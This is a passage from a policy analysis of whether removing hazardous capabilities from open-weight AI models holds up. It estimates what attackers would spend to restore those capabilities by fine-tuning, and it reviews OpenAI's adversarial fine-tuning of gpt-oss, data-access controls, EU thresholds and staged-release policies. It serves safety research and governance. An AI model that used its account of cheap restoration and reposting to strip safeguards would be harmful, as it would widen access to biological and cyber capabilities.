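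Nobody has surveyed what attackers can spend, so the following table is a rough judgement. It assumes that each actor has to restore the capability alone and that there is no cheaper way to get it.

| Actor | $100 | $100,000 | $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Stopped by lack of skill | Stopped | Stopped |
| Skilled developer | Not stopped | Usually stopped | Stopped |
| Professional team | Not stopped | Delayed or discouraged | Usually stopped |
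| Well-resourced group or state | Not stopped | Not stopped | Probably not stopped |

If recovery costs $100, lack of skill is the only real barrier, and that barrier may weaken as AI systems get better at writing and running training code. Maiwald and colleagues also warn that other methods, such as editing the weights directly, may be cheaper than the one they tested.

A cost of $100,000 would exclude most people acting alone. It would be less of an obstacle for someone who can use a university's or employer's chips for free, or who has stolen access to a cloud account. A criminal group or well-funded sect could afford it, but might prefer to spend the money on something else. For an actor that already has a laboratory and trained staff, restoring the capability could be a small part of the budget.

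If recovery cost $10 million, mainly states and large companies could still afford it. They could also afford to train their own specialised model, so removal would do little to stop them.

How useful each level of protection is depends on whom the developer is worried about. OpenAI's threshold for high biological capability, as Wallace and colleagues quote it, concerns models that give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. A novice in biology is often also a novice at training models, so even a fairly low recovery cost might be enough, but only if nobody else restores the model for them.

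### Reposted weights

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues that the interaction between the four groups matters more than any one group. A professional team can remove a safeguard and publish the resulting model for ordinary users to download. If restoring the capability costs $180,000 and 10,000 people download the model, that is $18 per user, though the users pay nothing.

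The relevant budget is therefore the largest budget of anyone willing both to restore the model and to share it. Fewer actors are willing to do both than are able to restore it. A state that wanted the ability for a weapons programme would have reason to keep the restored model secret. Maiwald and colleagues chose not to release their restored protein models, and OpenAI did not release the versions of gpt-oss that it had trained for harmful tasks.

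People already often repost models with their refusals removed, but removing refusals costs very little, and many users want such models for harmless reasons, such as writing violent fiction. Fewer people have a reason to spend $100,000 restoring detailed knowledge of viruses. Some virologists might do it for legitimate research and then publish the weights, as scientists often do. No one knows how often this would happen, but the frequency may matter more to the value of removal than the exact price of the chips.

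Once a restored model is public, taking it down achieves little. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. After its release, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually withdrawn, but copies still circulate. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models are now the most common tools for making such material.

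The platforms that host models can still make restored copies harder to find. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* suggests that they check users' identities and monitor usage, since the developer no longer can. It also describes watermarks in the weights that help identify which model a copy came from. A determined person can defeat these measures, and people often upload modified versions without the original model's usage restrictions.

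The size of very large models gives some practical protection against casual use. At two bytes per weight, 900 billion weights take up 1.8 terabytes, which is too much for any home computer to run at a reasonable speed. But a user could rent the necessary chips for a few hours or pay someone who hosts the restored model. If the restoration used LoRA, the person sharing it would only need to post a small adapter.

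### Scarce data as a separate barrier

An attacker can rent chips anywhere, but suitable training data may exist in only a few places. O'Brien and colleagues guessed that assembling the data could cost tens of thousands of dollars, hundreds of times the price of their fine-tuning run. If so, a developer might guard against relearning better by making the data hard to obtain than by making the model slow to learn.

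For biological models, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose dividing data into five Biosecurity Data Levels:

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing listed below | Most biological data |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses of animals, plants and other complex organisms | Genome and protein sequences |
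| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread between species or escape detection | Measurements of which hosts a virus can infect |
| 3 | How readily viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease or evade immunity | Laboratory measurements of these properties |
| 4 | How changes could make potential pandemic viruses worse than known strains | Measurements on such altered viruses |

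Level 0 would have no restrictions, and each higher level would have stricter controls. At the higher levels, scientists would work in trusted research environments, which are secure computer systems where they can run their own code but cannot remove the data. They could not export the weights of a model trained there on the most hazardous data. Data providers could also plant decoy records and watch for unusual downloads, so an attacker would run a greater risk of detection than when fine-tuning a model at home.

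Bloomfield and colleagues argue that controlling the data needed for harmful fine-tuning would reduce concern about releasing a model's weights. In the cost test, these controls would raise R without changing the model.

The data proposal assumes that a model's abilities closely follow the data that taught them. Maiwald and colleagues' protein experiments provide some support for this, though Maiwald also co-wrote the proposal, so the support isn't independent. Princeton's test of the genome model Evo 2 is evidence against it. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models use only sequences to predict how well a virus will thrive, without the laboratory measurements that the proposal's higher levels protect. If those predictions became accurate enough, they would have to revise the levels.

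The proposal also focuses on newly created data. Most of the virus sequences that Maiwald and colleagues used are already public, and controls can't make them private again. Text is even harder to control because a published paper can have thousands of copies, summaries and quotations. Datasets can also leak or be reposted, just as weights can. Someone who assembles a good dataset can reuse it on every filtered model released afterwards, so only the chip cost recurs with each new model.

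Controlling data has a drawback, since open data helps scientists respond to disease. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen that was causing a serious outbreak.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI ran one of the most detailed public tests of what an attacker could do with an open-weight model. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and roughly a seven-figure dollar budget for chips. This attacker could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train it much further.

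They trained one version to be as good as possible at biology, using biology questions and web search practice, and another to be as good as possible at cybersecurity. They then tested whether either version reached OpenAI's threshold for high capability, and whether it went well beyond what other open models could already do. The second test compares each version with the next best route to the same capability, which here is another open model.

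The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, but lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. In tests by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it was about level with o3 on average and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek-R1-0528, an open model that also had web access. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

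The cybersecurity version hardly improved. Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 hacking puzzles, but its gain on harder ones was within the margin of error. Without hints, it solved none of the exercises that simulated attacks on a whole network. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses that this training did not correct, such as managing time badly or giving up on promising approaches. Someone restoring a removed skill might face the same problem if the model's general abilities were too weak to support that skill.

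OpenAI reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that neither version reached high capability. On most biology tests, another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. The decision to release gpt-oss therefore depended on its limited ability and on what other open models could already do, not on the strength of a safeguard.

OpenAI's attempt to limit what gpt-oss learned about biology seems to have had little effect. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the pretraining data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well at biology as its general ability would predict, compared with o4-mini, a closed model trained without that reduction. Casper and colleagues cite this as a case of ineffective filtering. The result is weak evidence against filtering in general, because a model trained on half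 the text about a subject can still learn most of the subject.

The study only partly answers the relearning question. Wallace and colleagues did not train the model on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out, and they acknowledge that doing so might improve it further. They also show how performance in biology rose during fine-tuning, but not how much had been spent at each point. Plotting performance against cost would show whether $1,000 would have bought most of the same improvement.

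Wallace and colleagues' comparison with other models has a bias in the opposite direction. They didn't fine-tune the rival open models, so those models' worst-case abilities were probably higher than their scores. This makes the added risk from gpt-oss look larger than it was. But comparing each new model only with existing ones can also be misleading, because many small steps can add up to a dangerous level of ability. They recommend also judging a release by its total risk.

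### The European threshold for modified models

Under the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI, a model's provider has duties, and someone who modifies a model can become a provider too. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only in exceptional cases, when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the one-third threshold is 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, or about $110 million of chip time at the prices used above. Restoring an ability with 0.055% of the original computation would take about 1/600 of the threshold. Even the highest share measured for proteins, 0.42%, is only about 1/80 of it.

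Some modifiers can't find out or estimate how much computation the original model took to train. According to the law firm Freshfields, the threshold for them is a third of 10²⁵ operations (about $11 million) if the model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ (about $110,000) otherwise. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations would normally count as posing systemic risk, so the $11 million threshold would apply, and the $180,000 restoration would still be far below it.

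This gap, which Gomes objects to, is real. But the Commission set the threshold high so that ordinary companies could adapt a model without taking on its developer's duties, and someone planning an attack would be unlikely to comply anyway. The rule might matter more for a company or laboratory that restores a removed ability for legitimate reasons and publishes the weights. A duty based on what the modification restored would suit that case better than one based on computation, although regulators would find it harder to check.

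### When should a developer release the weights?

Developers can also respond to cheap relearning by releasing fewer weights. In December 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a policy that sorts its models into three tiers, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes the conditions:

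| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model but below the leading closed ones | Analysis of the risks, measures to reduce them, testing without external safeguards, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Evidence of a safety margin below critical thresholds, and approval by the committee |

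TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) adds that DeepSeek tests its candidates for open release without the safeguards of its online service. This is a sensible minimum, but it is a weaker test than OpenAI's fine-tuning because switching off filters leaves refusals and any unlearning in place. A developer relying on removal would also have to fine-tune the model on the removed subject.

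The first tier treats the strongest existing open model as the next best route. This is reasonable for a single release because a weaker model adds little to what attackers already have. But if every developer used this rule, one careless release would lower the standard for all the others. DeepSeek's limits also depend on expert judgement rather than fixed numbers, and ChinaTechNews reports that the company hasn't committed to publishing its full analysis for the top tier.

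The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes three zones based on risk. In the green zone, a developer can release the weights fully if the risk would be acceptable even from maliciously fine-tuned versions. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages, and in the red zone, the developer suspends the release. Z.AI had already released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Selected security partners first tested it in controlled settings, then wider access followed, and the company published the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete.

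Waiting has a clear advantage because a developer can still release a model's weights later, but can't undo a release. It also gives others time to prepare, for example by fixing software that the model could help attack. But in the meantime, researchers and small companies lose some of the benefits of open weights, such as being able to study the model's internals and run it on private data.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) also favour releasing models in tiers, with more openness for models that their developers can show are safe. They point out that without a common standard, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Another company's release can therefore undermine a single developer's decision to withhold a model, just as it can undermine a decision to remove a capability.

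### How much should removal count?

Most people who propose removal see it as one of several layers of protection. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes filtering as among the most durable defences available for open weights but recommends combining it with others, because researchers haven't established which training text leads to which abilities. The cost test partly supports this view. Filtering raises the chip cost from about a cent to tens of dollars, which is still trivial for an attacker, but the attacker also needs data. If access to that data is restricted and no equivalent open model exists, the attacker faces a barrier that ordinary unlearning doesn't create.

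These layers aren't independent, however. Suppose filtering and data controls each stop 90% of would-be attackers. If the two were independent, only 1% would get past both. But someone with the skill and contacts to assemble restricted data can almost certainly fine-tune a model too. If the same people overcome both barriers, up to 10% get through.

The argument that removal gives false assurance is strongest when a developer uses it to justify releasing a model that would otherwise stay closed. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that evaluations can make safeguards look more durable than they are. If a company publishes a model because of a low test score, and $80 of fine-tuning restores the ability, the removal has made people less safe. This objection doesn't apply to a developer that would have released the model anyway, in which case even weak removal may prevent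 some accidental or casual misuse.

A developer can avoid most of the false assurance by deciding whether to release the model as if an attacker with a stated budget had already tried to restore the ability. The developer would then have to report how much it spent on its own recovery attempt, what data it used, and how the result compared with other open models. Maiwald and colleagues similarly conclude from their low recovery costs that developers may also have to control access to the model or the relevant data.

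Restriction also has critics. In *Our position on open-weights models* (July 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese open models because the people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He accepts that open weights can carry extra risk, and would require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He says these tests would have to be global to be effective.

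Axios reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the American government not to restrict open weights. Anthropic's Dario Amodei disputes the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He argues that in biology, an attacker might be able to turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. These companies all have commercial interests in the outcome. For example, Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Nvidia sells the chips that run open ones.

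Gomes argues more broadly that restricting open weights is misguided, because many countries can't train leading models themselves and restrictions would leave them dependent on foreign companies or push their users towards unsupervised sources. As evidence that restrictions displace activity, Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced chips despite American export controls. This shows that some people evade controls, but not that controls fail to reduce total activity. Even a partial reduction could be worthwhile, particularly for dangerous abilities.

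Gomes would instead build safeguards into the hardware, such as chips that can certify what they are running and limits on large jobs that lack a certificate. Such a system might detect the $180,000 restoration, which would occupy 1,000 chips for two days. It would be much less likely to detect a protein model's recovery, which needs one chip for less than a day, because a limit low enough to cover that job would also cover much ordinary research.
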